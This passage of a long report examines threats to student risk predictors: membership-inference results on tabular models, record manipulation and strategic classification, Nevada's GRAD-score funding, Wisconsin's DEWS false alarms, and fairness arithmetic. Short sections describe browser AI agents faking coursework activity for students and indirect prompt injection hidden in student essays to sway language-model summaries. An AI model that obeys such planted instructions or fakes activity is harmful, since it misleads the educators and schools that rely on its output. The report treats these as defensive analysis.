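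The Open University dataset may also be unusually safe. Before publishing it, the university applied *k-anonymity*, which ensures that each record shares its identifying details with a minimum number of others. Liu, Shakya and colleagues suspect that this is why they found so few outliers in it. A school's own database would still contain outliers, such as the student with 60 absences who graduated.

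Those researchers used the same dataset to test adding noise at three points: to the input data, during training, and to the finished predictions. They measured leakage as the attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, and it never rose much above 0.02. But they tried values of epsilon up to 10,000, which gives practically no protection. Since the attack barely worked even at that setting, its failure at low epsilon is weak evidence that the noise prevented leakage.

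Being in the training data can also affect someone even if nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's old records shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later records, sometimes even after the patient's health has changed. A school model trained on several years of data per student might likewise keep rating a student by an earlier bad year, though the evidence for this effect is medical.

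### Models and explanations that expose training records

The risk is much clearer in tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which keep and reuse their training rows. Alrawajfeh and colleagues attacked TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, using 1,014 records from a maternal health dataset. The attack AUC was about 0.75 for TabPFN and 0.77 for TabICL. For the most exposed 5% of records, it was at least 0.86 for TabPFN and at least 0.98 for TabICL.

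*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for TabPFN on five other datasets, none about education. An attack that used the model's probabilities had an average AUC of 0.73 and identified 9.9% of members while misidentifying 1% of non-members as members. These are the rates that raised the suspicion about counseling from 10% to 52%. When the model returned only its predicted category, the AUC of a passive attack fell to 0.55. A dashboard that shows flags instead of scores would therefore reveal less, but it would not guarantee privacy. An attacker who could also insert rows into the data raised the AUC to 0.96.

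These models appeal to schools because they work well on small datasets without any training, but this also makes them risky. A college might well choose one for its 100 counseling students.

Some explanations reveal training records directly. A dashboard might justify a score by showing the most similar or most influential past students, such as one with 41 absences and a suspension who did not graduate. Anyone who recognizes that student learns the outcome without having to attack the model. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) tested explanations of this type on a census dataset and found that the likelihood of disclosure was 10% overall but 21% for Asian and Pacific Islander people, who made up about 3% of the data. An explanation that only lists reasons such as "attendance" and "grades" does not carry this particular risk.

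### Synthetic students

A district could give researchers or a vendor made-up student records instead of real ones. It would fit a generator to its real records and use it to produce new rows with similar patterns. *Synthetic Data in Education* (2026) compares simple resampling with deep generative models for this purpose. *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals* (2026) uses a copula, a statistical tool that describes each column separately and then describes how the columns vary together.

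Synthetic records describe students who don't exist, but they can still reveal information about real ones. One common form of resampling creates a new row partway between two real ones. If only two students in the district missed more than 100 days, a synthetic student with 110 absences reveals something about both. A deep generator can also memorize a rare record and reproduce it almost exactly.

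Fitting the generator with differential privacy limits this. The district can then share the synthetic rows, and anyone can train any model on them, without further privacy loss. Differential privacy again reduces accuracy. Liu, Shakya and colleagues cite studies in which synthetic student data stayed useful under differential privacy and became more useful as epsilon rose.

Wahdany and colleagues built a version of this idea for TabPFN. They divided the private rows among several copies of the model, used the copies' votes to label made-up rows, and added noise to the votes. They gave the final model only the made-up rows and their labels. This reduced the likelihood-ratio attack's success to near chance at both values of epsilon they tried. The model's balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%, fell from 76.7% without protection to 71.2% at an epsilon of 10. At an epsilon of 1, which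 is low enough for the privacy guarantee to be meaningful, it was 55.6%.

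## Changing a student's inputs to change the score

In the invented district, six more recorded absences would raise the ninth-grader's score from 0.17 to 0.27. That is over the cutoff, so the district would flag the student even though nobody had changed the model or its training data.

Input manipulation means changing the records fed to a finished model in order to change a student's score. It is probably the easiest attack on a school predictor. The people who enter attendance and grades do so every day, and a change takes effect the next time the district calculates scores.

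### Four explanations for one record

Suppose instead that a student with one failed course was heading for 18 absences but finishes the year with 12 on record. At least four events could explain this.

| What happened | Is the record accurate? | Has the risk fallen? | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk deleted six absences | No | No | The edit log and the teachers' attendance sheets |
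| On six days, the student answered the morning roll call and then left | Yes, if the school counts only the roll call | Probably not | Attendance in later classes |
| The student came to school on six days they would once have missed | Yes | Probably | Later grades and attendance |
| A substitute teacher took no attendance on six days, and the software marked everyone present | No | No | Blank attendance sheets for the whole class |

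The first row is a falsified record. The second row is behavior performed only for the score, if the student did it to avoid a flag. The third is real improvement, and the fourth is missing data. The model gives all four students a score of 0.17 because it uses only the number 12.

An edit log would expose the clerk but not the student who left after roll call, because nobody edited that student's record. It would also show nothing unusual about the substitute's six days. A rule that flagged every sudden drop in absences would catch more cases, but it would also wrongly flag the student who had started coming to school.

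Missing data can raise or lower a score, depending on how the software fills the gap. If the ninth-grader's attendance for the whole year is missing and the export treats a blank as zero, the score falls from 0.17 to 0.06. If the export fills in a district average of nine days, the score is 0.13. A missing record is manipulation only if somebody left it blank on purpose, which is hard to prove.

### Who wants a higher score, and who wants a lower one

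Families may want a higher score to get the tutoring, or a lower one because they fear a flag will lower teachers' expectations or put the student in an easier course. A counselor with a full caseload might also prefer fewer flags.

A school can have reasons both to exaggerate absences and to understate them. More recorded absences may bring in support staff or money, but they also make the school look worse to parents and to the officials who rate it. That reduces a principal's temptation to exaggerate absences for funding but does not remove it.

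The type of cutoff also affects who is harmed. With a fixed cutoff of 0.25, a false flag adds a student to the list. If the district instead flags the top 15%, a false flag pushes another student off the list, and that student's family won't know why.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules that people can see and respond to. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treat it as a game in which the designer publishes a rule and each person then decides whether to change their own features. In slightly simplified notation, a person whose true record is *x* presents the record *z* that maximizes:

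*b* × *f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*)

Here *f*(*z*) is 1 if the rule gives record *z* the result the person wants and 0 otherwise, *b* is what that result is worth to them, and *c*(*x*, *z*) is the cost of changing *x* into *z*. The designer wants a rule that still gives as many people as possible the result their true records deserve after everyone has responded to it.

Suppose tutoring is worth $1,000 to a family, and each false absence costs them $150 in trouble and risk. Six false absences cost $900, less than the tutoring is worth, but seven cost $1,050. Students with one failed course are flagged at 18 absences, so their families will cheat if the true number is between 12 and 17.

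The district could respond by raising the requirement for these students to 24. A student with 18 true absences can then reach it with six false ones, while a student with 17 would need seven. If every family exaggerates whenever doing so is worthwhile, the district flags exactly the students it originally meant to flag.

But a child with 20 absences and an honest family now gets no tutoring. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that rules which protect the designer better against gaming also make it harder for people who already deserved the good result to get it.

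The original model assumes that each person controls their own features, but a ninth-grader doesn't enter the attendance data, and a school that does can alter hundreds of records for its own benefit. The model also assumes that changing a feature never changes the correct decision, so a student who really attends more would count as gaming the rule. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that a designer who wants to reward improvement has to know which features cause the outcome. Attendance probably affects graduation, so rewarding it makes sense, but logging in to a grades website may only be something that engaged families tend to do.

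### When acting on a score changes the data

A prediction can change the outcomes it is about even if nobody cheats. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this a general theory in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary training assumes that the records come from a fixed source. In their version the source depends on the model, and the quantity to minimize is:

average loss of model θ on records drawn from *D*(θ)

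The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, and *D*(θ) for the records that appear once people use a model with those weights. Strategic classification is the special case in which the records change because people respond to the rule.

Suppose 40% of a certain group of students would fail to graduate without help. The district gives more help to students with higher scores, and the help lowers the group's failure rate by half of its score:

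next failure rate = 0.40 − 0.5 × current score

The first model gives the group a score of 0.40, and the students get enough help that only 20% fail. A model trained on those results scores the group at 0.20, so the students get less help and 30% fail. Further rounds give 0.25 and 0.275, and the score settles near 0.27. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that it best fits the data its own use produces. A score of 0.27 is then accurate, but a reader could easily misunderstand it, because 40% of these students would still fail without help.

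Repeated retraining does not always converge. Suppose the district helps only students with scores of 0.25 or more, and the help halves their failure rate. Students who first score 0.40 get help, so 20% of them fail. The retrained model then gives similar students a score of 0.20, so they get no help, 40% fail, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. A sharp cutoff can violate the second condition.

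Each round of this cycle would take the invented district more than three years because it has to wait for the labels. But a student can lose the flag within a year if the help changes their features, as when tutoring prevents a failed course.

### Nevada's GRAD score

In most places, the reward for changing a risk score is some tutoring, but in Nevada it is money, because the state pays school districts and charter schools extra for students it classes as at risk. "At risk" used to mean eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, according to Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 387.1211* (2022). A 2023 law changed the definition, and *NRS 387.1211* now covers a pupil "within the quintile of pupils determined to be most in need" of help to graduate.

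The state picks out that fifth with the GRAD score from Infinite Campus. On its scale of 50 to 150, a low score means high risk, unlike in the invented district. Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, an analysis by the research organization WestEd, describe the procedure:

1. The vendor's model calculates a score for every student from data on grades, attendance, behavior, home and economic stability.
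2. On or around October 1, the state finds the score that marks off the lowest fifth of students statewide.
3. It counts the students at or below that score in each district, leaving out English learners and students in special education, who bring their schools money under other headings.
4. In the next fiscal year, each student counted brings an extra 35% of the state's base amount. In fiscal 2025 the base was $9,414, so the extra was $3,294.

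*A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that the cutoff was a score of 72 in the first year. Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show a large effect on the count. The last column is the total divided by the number of students.

| School year | Measure | Students funded | Total | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Lunch eligibility | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
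| 2023–24 | GRAD score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | GRAD score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

News reports put the earlier count at 288,000. On either figure, the count fell by more than three-quarters while the total money almost tripled, so some schools gained and others lost. Mater Academy of Nevada, a charter school group, went from 1,951 funded students to 45, and its at-risk money fell from about $470,000 to $141,000. Lieberman reports that another charter school had three qualifying students out of 800, and that all three had graduated by the time the money came.

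### What 50 students near the line are worth

Suppose a Nevada district has 50 students with scores just above the line, none of them English learners or in special education. If somebody changes enough records before October 1 to bring all 50 scores down to the line, the district gains 50 × $3,294, or $164,700, in the next fiscal year.

If the cutoff were fixed at 72, the state would bear the cost. But only a fifth of students can qualify, so when 50 enter the group, about 50 elsewhere must leave. If all those who left had been bringing in at-risk money, other districts would lose the same $164,700.

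The real loss to other districts would probably be smaller. The department's figures for 2024–25 show 94,673 students in the at-risk group, but only 60,727 of them (64%) brought in at-risk money. If the same share applied to the 50 displaced students, their districts would lose about $105,000 for 32 of them, and the state would pay the remaining $59,000. A district with accurate records can therefore lose money because another district altered its records.

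The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. If one large district fixes a fault that had been hiding thousands of absences, its students' scores drop, the cutoff moves, and students elsewhere stop qualifying.

### A secret formula that staff can watch at work

Infinite Campus has published the model's 75 factors but not their weights. The company rejects the charge of secrecy. According to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, it has pointed out that district officials can see their students' scores in real time. That is a reasonable answer for a counselor who wants to know which students need help, but the scores don't show parents or taxpayers how the state arrived at the list.

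It also shows staff which students are near last year's line. The Kentucky Department of Education describes a "category impact" forecast that, like the company's "room for improvement" scores, is meant to help staff choose the right support. The forecast would work equally well for choosing which record to alter.

Other features of the system make manipulation harder. According to *Taking the Mystery Out of Early Warning*, a presentation by Infinite Campus employees Gordee and Schaaf, missing five days of school in a row may count against a student with low grades and a pattern of certain behaviors but not against one with high grades. The company also updates the model every year. Nobody can know the exact cutoff in advance, because it depends on every other student in the state. A school that wanted to be sure of 50 extra students would have to push their scores well below last year's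 cutoff, which would require more false records and increase the chance of discovery.

Some of the inputs would be very easy to change. One feature that Gordee and Schaaf list as highly predictive compares how often a guardian logs in to the parent portal with the student's unexcused absences. Fewer logins presumably suggest higher risk, so a parent who checks grades every evening may slightly reduce the school's funding without knowing it. A school could affect the feature just by reminding parents about the portal less often.

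### Missing records

Gordee and Schaaf explain that the GRAD score uses only features for which a student has data. An empty field therefore changes which features the model uses, and it is hard for an outsider to predict whether the score will rise or fall.

Infinite Campus' *Early Warning* recommends two years of records and warns that scores will shift during a district's first year on the system, when there is no earlier year for comparison. The company's founder told Lieberman that the model predicts better for a ninth-grader who has been in the state since kindergarten than for a third-grader, and that it may do poorly for an eleventh-grader who has just arrived from a state that does not use the software.

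Staff can also leave out data without realizing it matters. A 2024 evaluation by the Guinn Center, a Nevada research group, found that some principals did not know what the 75 factors were and so might not be recording the right data, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*. A school with careless discipline records could lose money to a school with careful ones, even if their students behaved identically.

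*Using AI to Guide School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) notes that this gives every school a financial reason to keep better records. Better records are good in themselves, but the incentive may be lopsided. A school gains by finding a missing suspension, but may gain nothing by finding a missing certificate that excuses an absence. If staff search hard only for records that make students look worse, the data can give a false overall picture even when every entry is true.

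### How much the list changes each year

Tanner and colleagues compared the GRAD score with *direct certification*, a poverty measure that counts students who automatically qualify for free or reduced-price meals because their family receives certain public assistance. They followed the October counts from 2022–23 to 2023–24. Each percentage is a share of the first year's group.

| Change in one year | GRAD score | Direct certification |
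|---|---|---|
| Left because the measure no longer applied | 27% | 12% |
| Joined because the measure newly applied | 30% | 9% |
| Left for any reason | 47% | 28% |
| Joined for any reason | 43% | 24% |
| Net change in the total | −3.6% | −4.0% |

The statewide total was about equally stable under both measures, but the GRAD score led to far more turnover among individual students. The rest of the turnover came from students moving in and out of the public schools and from changes in their eligibility for other programs.

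The effect on a single district could be severe. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 36% of its funded students in a year under the GRAD score but would have lost 7% under direct certification. Its at-risk funding fell from $15.4 million to $10.4 million. The GRAD score was more stable in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, where the number of funded students barely changed but would have fallen 5% under the poverty measure.

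In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now argues that the formula punishes success because students lose support once that support starts to work. It points to the nearly 17,000 students who lost their at-risk status because of the GRAD score. The same cycle occurs in the invented example, where help lowers a student's score and the student then loses the help as a result.

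However, the turnover does not prove that this happened to most of the 17,000. A student's score can also improve because somebody completed a record or because the company updated the model, and a student can leave the lowest fifth because other students' scores got worse. Nobody has published a breakdown of these causes.

### The case for the score, and the replies

The best argument for the GRAD score is that lunch eligibility no longer distinguished one student from another. Tanner and colleagues found that 82% of Nevada students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Split among that many students, the old payment came to $246 each, and a state official told Lieberman that a school couldn't do anything useful for a student with about $200.

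The students the score selects seem to need help. In 2023–24, 60% scored at the lowest of four levels in English, compared with 26% of other students. In mathematics, the figures were 70% and 32%. The selected students were also twice as likely to attend a school with the state's lowest rating. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the score targets money more precisely than a broad category such as poverty or foster care.

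That conclusion depends on the score being accurate, as they say. Test results are among the model's inputs, so it is unsurprising that students with low GRAD scores also have low test scores. Lieberman reports that Infinite Campus has given Nevada figures that put the model's accuracy at about 95%. About 19% of the state's students don't graduate on time, so a model that predicted on-time graduation for everyone would already be right about 81% of the time.

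Graduation rates for the at-risk group are not much help either. They appeared to rise from 24% to 63%, but WestEd's Sean Tanner told the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) that twice as many students in the graduating class now counted as at risk, so the two figures describe different kinds of students.

Critics mostly accept that the selected students need help but object to the limit on how many are selected. Educate Nevada Now would instead use direct certification, which it estimates would cover 90,000 to 100,000 students. The figures in Tanner and colleagues' analysis imply about 150,000. Dividing the $200 million among 150,000 students would provide about $1,330 per student.

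New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) argues for publishing the method and replacing the cutoff with a sliding scale. A sliding scale would also reduce the reward for a small manipulation. Suppose the full $3,294 applied at a score of 62 or below and fell steadily to nothing at 82. Lowering a student's score by one point would then bring in $165, whereas at present one point can bring in the whole amount. However, a school could gain by lowering the score of any student between 62 and 82, so a dishonest school would have more records to choose from.

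### Has any school manipulated the score?

There appears to be no documented case of a Nevada school altering records to raise its at-risk count. The commission's minutes, the WestEd analysis and the press coverage are about volatility, transparency and missing data. Educate Nevada Now, one of the formula's harshest critics, does not accuse schools of this.

There is some evidence that people notice such incentives. An earlier Nevada grant, SB 178, funded schools with struggling students until their results improved. Educate Nevada Now reproduces a newspaper quotation in which one principal recalled parents asking why the school didn't "let it slide a year and get funding back." The parents were talking about real performance, not false records, and nothing suggests that the school acted on the idea.

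The lack of documented cases is only modestly reassuring. In one year, 19,055 students became newly eligible because of their GRAD scores. If fifty of them had qualified falsely, they would be about a quarter of 1% of the total, and no one could detect them from the counts alone.

### Where the law stood in late 2026

State officials have been looking for a replacement or a repair since the first year. On March 22, 2024, the funding commission voted in favor of taking the fixed fifth out of the law and letting the State Board of Education set the number of students every two years. The change needs legislation. As of May 2026, Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) still listed it as one of four possible topics for the single bill the commission may request.

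A subcommittee of the State Board has examined alternatives that combine direct certification with low test scores. The Nevada State Board of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025) reports that the subcommittee's members and advisers worried about relying on opaque algorithms and about students in kindergarten and grades 10 and 11 with no test results. The subcommittee took no action. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) lists requests to study a variable threshold, ways to smooth the yearly swings, and a public index that would approximate the GRAD score with fewer variables.

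Hernandez (2026) reports in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* that in November 2026 officials were proposing changes to the wider funding formula to help districts with falling enrollment. Nevada's legislature next meets in regular session in February 2027, so the lowest-fifth rule remains in place until then unless a special session has changed it.

Two of the ideas under discussion, smoothing and a single count day, would affect manipulation as well as budgets. Under a three-year average, 50 false students in one year would still bring in the full $164,700, but it would be paid in thirds, giving auditors more time before the last of the money arrives. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) records an April vote for a single count day for both base and weighted funding, which would let districts settle their budgets early.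 Because the date would be known in advance, a dishonest school would also know exactly when its records need to look bad.

### Coursework done by an AI agent

College students have always been able to fake the online activity that predictors use, but faking a whole semester of it used to take a lot of time. An AI agent that controls a web browser can now log in, open the readings, post in a discussion and submit a quiz while the student does something else. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Perplexity's Comet browser, both released in July 2025, made such agents available to ordinary users.

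There is good evidence that AI-written work can pass as a student's own. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised exams under the names of 33 invented psychology students at a British university. The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to detect 94% of the submissions, which on average earned better grades than real students' work. The researchers submitted the exam answers themselves, so the study is not direct evidence about agents that browse a course for weeks.

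An invented example shows how faked activity can weaken a predictor. In a course of 1,000 students, 600 are active online and 10% of them fail. The other 400 are inactive and 40% of them fail. A model that flags inactive students catches 160 of the 220 failures, or 73%. Now suppose 100 of the inactive students use an agent to click through the course, and they still fail at the same rate in a supervised exam. The model flags only the remaining 300 inactive students and catches 120 failures, or 55%. It misses 40 more failing students than before because the agent made them appear active.

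A supervised exam gives the college a true label, so a retrained model would put less weight on clicks. But if the agent also completes all the graded work, the student passes and the label is wrong too. The predictor would then seem accurate, because high activity would again correlate with passing, even though the student had learned little.

It is unclear how much of the activity in real college logs comes from agents. A college would struggle to find out, because an agent may use the student's own browser and account. Very fast or very regular clicking can suggest an agent, but an agent can slow down, and a student who opens ten readings in a minute may be downloading them to read offline. The log does not record that offline reading, which is another case of missing data.

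### Hidden instructions in student writing

Some tools use a language model to summarize or rate essays, messages or counselors' notes. A student could include text in an essay that the model treats as an instruction instead of assessing it. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. If the summary or rating feeds into a risk score, this is a form of input manipulation. The invented district's formula is not vulnerable to it because its only inputs are three numbers.

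No filter reliably catches every such instruction, so the safest approach is to limit what the tool can do. A language model that summarizes an essay does not need access to the gradebook or permission to change scores. Staff should also read the original text before making any important decision based on the summary.

### Features that are hard to fake

A district can discourage manipulation by choosing features that the people with a motive can't easily change. Direct certification depends on public assistance records, which a school can't edit. A test marked outside the school is harder to alter than a teacher's grade, although a student can still do badly on purpose.

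This is a security argument for a poverty measure, separate from the fairness and stability arguments that dominate the debate in Nevada. But a poverty measure predicts less accurately. Gordee and Schaaf list meal-program status among the weak predictors and the feature based on portal logins among the strong ones. The features that predict best in past data may do so partly because nobody yet had a reason to fake them.

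Using records from a longer period also helps. Shifting a two-year average takes more false entries than shifting a single semester's, but the average also responds more slowly when a student's situation really changes. That delay could defeat the purpose of an early warning system. It matters less for an annual funding formula, so a state could reasonably use one set of features to find students who need help and another to distribute money.

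### Cross-checks and audits

A cross-check compares a record with evidence from a different source. If a student has six new absences, the district can look for submitted classwork or cafeteria purchases on the same days. If six absences disappear, it can ask whether the afternoon teachers saw the student. These checks are better for investigating doubtful records than for routine monitoring, because collecting every student's purchases and logins would create a new privacy problem.

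Patterns across many students can show where to look for altered records. Suppose that, among students with one failed course, 40 have 17 absences, 75 have 18 and 38 have 19. The cutoff is 18, so the bulge suggests that someone may be adding absences to reach it. In Nevada, nobody knows the cutoff in advance, so a bulge would be more spread out and harder to see. A useful alternative is to compare edits in the weeks before October 1 with edits in the weeks after.

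Random audits don't need such a clue. If 50 of a district's 1,000 funded students have false records, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor must compare the sampled records with outside evidence, such as a teacher's own notes or a call to the family, because a false entry in the database looks the same as a true one.

Audits deter cheating only if the penalty for getting caught exceeds repayment. Suppose a district that falsifies 50 records has a 20% chance of discovery, and the only penalty is returning the money. Its expected gain is 80% of $164,700, or about $132,000. To cancel that gain, the state would need to add a fine of about $659,000, which would hurt the district's students. Penalizing the responsible staff instead would avoid that harm, provided the rules protect people who make honest mistakes.

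Schools would also have less reason to cheat if real improvement did not cost them money so quickly. Nevada could keep paying for a student for one more year after their score rises above the line. Doing this for the 16,984 students who lost their status that way would have cost about $56 million at the fiscal 2025 rate. Without new money, the state would have to take that amount from the payments for everyone else.

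## Harm from using the predictions when nobody attacks the system

Even with accurate records and no tampering, the invented district's model flags 900 students who will graduate on time and misses 400 who will not. The harm to these 1,300 students depends on what staff do with the list. An unneeded offer of tutoring may take up a few of a student's afternoons, but a place in an easier math course or a visit from the police could do much more harm.

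### Whether this belongs in a threat model

Security work usually starts from an attacker, so including harm without one takes some justifying. The argument has four premises:

1. A threat model helps people decide what to protect and where to spend their effort.
2. A school has to protect its students' education and reputation as well as its data.
3. Ordinary use of a risk predictor can damage these as badly as an attack can.
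4. The same staff and the same budget have to deal with both.

If all of this is true, a district that lists only attacks in its threat model will spend too much on passwords and too little on checking which students its model gets wrong. The claim that most needs evidence is that ordinary use can do as much damage as an attack.

A critic could reply that if a wrong prediction is a threat, so is a confusing dashboard or a dull tutor, and the threat model becomes a list of every problem at the school. Defects also differ from attacks because attackers adapt. A student who can no longer guess the attendance clerk's password may try the principal's, but when the district corrects a biased model, no one is trying to get around the fix.

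The point about adaptation is right, and it is a good reason to list attacks separately from other harms. The list of other harms stays manageable if it includes only those that reach a student through the system's data, scores or flags. It would include a cutoff that gives tutoring to the wrong students, but not the dull tutor, because the tutoring would be just as dull if a teacher had chosen the students.

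If the threat model left out every harm without an attacker, a district would also need to know the motive behind a harm to decide whether to include it. Districts often can't establish the motive, as with the ninth-grader's six deleted absences.

### How Wisconsin labelled its students

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is the best-documented case of a predictor that may have harmed students without being attacked. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that the state's Department of Public Instruction asked in 2011 for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker instead cut nearly $800 million from public school funding over two years, which also eliminated the grant program. The department began piloting DEWS in 2012, partly as a substitute for funding.

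Wisconsin hoped to narrow some of the country's widest racial gaps in graduation rates by identifying middle school students who were likely to drop out later. In 2022, 94% of the state's White students graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic students and 71% of Black students.

DEWS used more than 40 features, including race, gender, family income, test scores, attendance and discipline. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students, with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk. The department's guide for schools did not mention that the inputs included race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch.

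Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, explain how the department converted DEWS scores into color labels. A score was the estimated chance that a student would graduate on time, so a low score meant high risk. The department set a cutoff of 0.785 and allowed a margin of error, which was about 0.03 for almost everyone. The system labeled students red if their score plus the margin was below the cutoff, green if their score minus the margin was above it, and yellow otherwise. With a margin of 0.03, a score of 0.74 was red, 0.77 yellow and 0.82 green. Each year, about 11% of students were labeled red and 6% yellow.

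The dashboard showed students with a score of 0.74 in red, even though about three in four of them will graduate on time if the score is read as a probability.

### The false alarms, and who counted them

In 2023 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues found something similar in the records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. Just under 70% of the students labelled red graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow, 97% of those labelled green and about 90% of all students.

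Students with a red label were about three times as likely as average to miss on-time graduation, but most of them still graduated. A teacher with no training could easily take the label to mean that the student was going to fail. Training was scarce, and one superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

The most widely repeated figures are that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Wisconsin state staff calculated these gaps in 2021, in an unpublished analysis that The Markup obtained. A summary by the campaign group Privacy International, *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, reads as if researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had calculated them. The Berkeley study, by Perdomo and colleagues,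 compared the groups in a different way.

"False alarm rate" could mean the share of flags that are wrong, or the false positive rate, which is the share of eventual graduates whom the model flagged. The false positive rate fits the numbers much better. Flagged Black students presumably graduate on time less often than the 71% rate for all Black students, so at most about 71% of their flags can be wrong. If the 42-point gap were in the share of wrong flags, at most 29% of White students' flags would be wrong, and the overall share could not be close to three-quarters.

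### How equally reliable flags produce unequal false alarms

False positive rates can differ between groups even if a flag indicates the same risk in each. Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each. In both, flagged students have a 40% risk of not graduating on time and unflagged students have a 5% risk, but the model flags 100 students in group A and 400 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
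| Flagged, will not graduate on time | 40 | 160 |
| Flagged, will graduate on time | 60 | 240 |
| Not flagged, will not graduate on time | 45 | 30 |
| Not flagged, will graduate on time | 855 | 570 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 40 of 85 (47%) | 160 of 190 (84%) |
| False positive rate | 60 of 915 (6.6%) | 240 of 810 (29.6%) |

Among students who will graduate, those in group B are more than four times as likely to get a flag as those in group A. A counselor is still right to trust the flags equally in both groups.

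The general relationship takes three steps. Let *p* be the share of a group that will not graduate on time.

1. The correct flags, as a share of the group, are *p* × recall.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones.
3. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who will graduate, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

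If two groups have different values of *p*, an imperfect model with the same precision and recall for both must have a different false positive rate for each. In the example, group B's false positive rate would still be about 2.5 times as high as group A's if recall were equal.

In Wisconsin, the odds of not graduating on time, *p*/(1 − *p*), were about 0.41 for Black students, 0.22 for Hispanic students and 0.064 for White students. With equal precision and recall, the formula gives Black students a false positive rate 6.4 times that of White students, and Hispanic students a rate 3.4 times as high. If the White rate was 7.8%, the rates would be about 50% for Black students and 27% for Hispanic students, or 42 and 19 points higher. The 7.8% is chosen to match the reported gap for Black students, but the gap for Hispanic students was not fitted and is still close to the reported 18 points.

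The match may be partly luck, since the graduation rates come from a single year and precision and recall surely varied between the groups. But it suggests that unequal graduation rates could produce most of the gap even if the flags were equally reliable. The gap would still be harmful, because on these figures half of the Black students who went on to graduate would have been flagged.

Forcing the rates to be equal can mean missing more students at risk or wrongly flagging more who are not. In the example, the district could withdraw flags in group B at random until the false positive rate fell to 6.6%. It would have to withdraw about 310 of the 400 flags, including about 125 for students who would not graduate on time. It could instead flag about 220 more students at random in group A, only 11 of whom would be at real risk. A more precise model would narrow the gap without this trade-off.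 At a precision of 80%, there would be one wrong flag for every four correct ones, instead of six wrong flags, so at the same recall both rates and the gap between them would be a sixth as large.

### More accurate scores and a later place in the queue

Perdomo and colleagues checked how often students with a given DEWS score graduated. The scores were too pessimistic for every group examined, but less so, and in that sense more accurate, for non-White students, students with disabilities and students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch.

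The smaller error for non-White students could still work against them. Among students who had an 80% chance of graduating on time, White students had a score of about 0.35 and non-White students a score of about 0.60. Suppose a school has one tutoring place left and two students with this chance, one from each group. If the school starts from the lowest score, as the system's design encouraged, the White student gets the place. Perdomo and colleagues found the same ordering across the whole range of scores.

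This can be true even though the state found that Black students got far more false alarms. The false positive rate is calculated over everyone in a group who graduates, so it rises when many members of the group are near or below the cutoff. The queue comparison is between two students who are equally at risk. False alarms matter more if a flag mainly brings stigma, and the order of the queue matters more if a flag mainly brings help.

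Adjusting each group's scores could correct the queue, so that a score of 0.80, for example, would mean an 80% chance for everyone. Perdomo and colleagues recommend fixing such disparities while building the model. Deleting race from the inputs is unlikely to be enough, since income, school and test scores give a model much of the same information. Earlier college studies found that leaving out race and similar attributes barely changed a model's accuracy and left most of the disparities in place.

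The department declined to answer The Markup's questions about DEWS in detail. A spokesperson denied that the analysis was racist, calling it "math that reflects our systems", but said those systems were racist. The figures are compatible with both claims, because a model can measure an unequal school system fairly well and still distribute its errors, and the help based on its predictions, unequally among students.

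The state withdrew the scores in October 2023, six months after the investigation appeared. In its notice, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told districts to keep using local data to prevent dropouts and did not mention race or false alarms.

### The same pattern in college models

In *Inside the Black Box* (2023; published in *AERA Open* in 2024), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues tested models that predict whether a student at a four-year college will earn a bachelor's degree. They used a national survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002, and the models predicted whether each person had a degree eight years after they were expected to finish high school.

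The table lists the main errors reported in Sparks (2024), *College-Success Algorithms Often Get It Wrong for Students of Color*, and in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students*. The study treats earning a degree as the "positive" result, so its false negatives are false positives in the terms used for the invented district.

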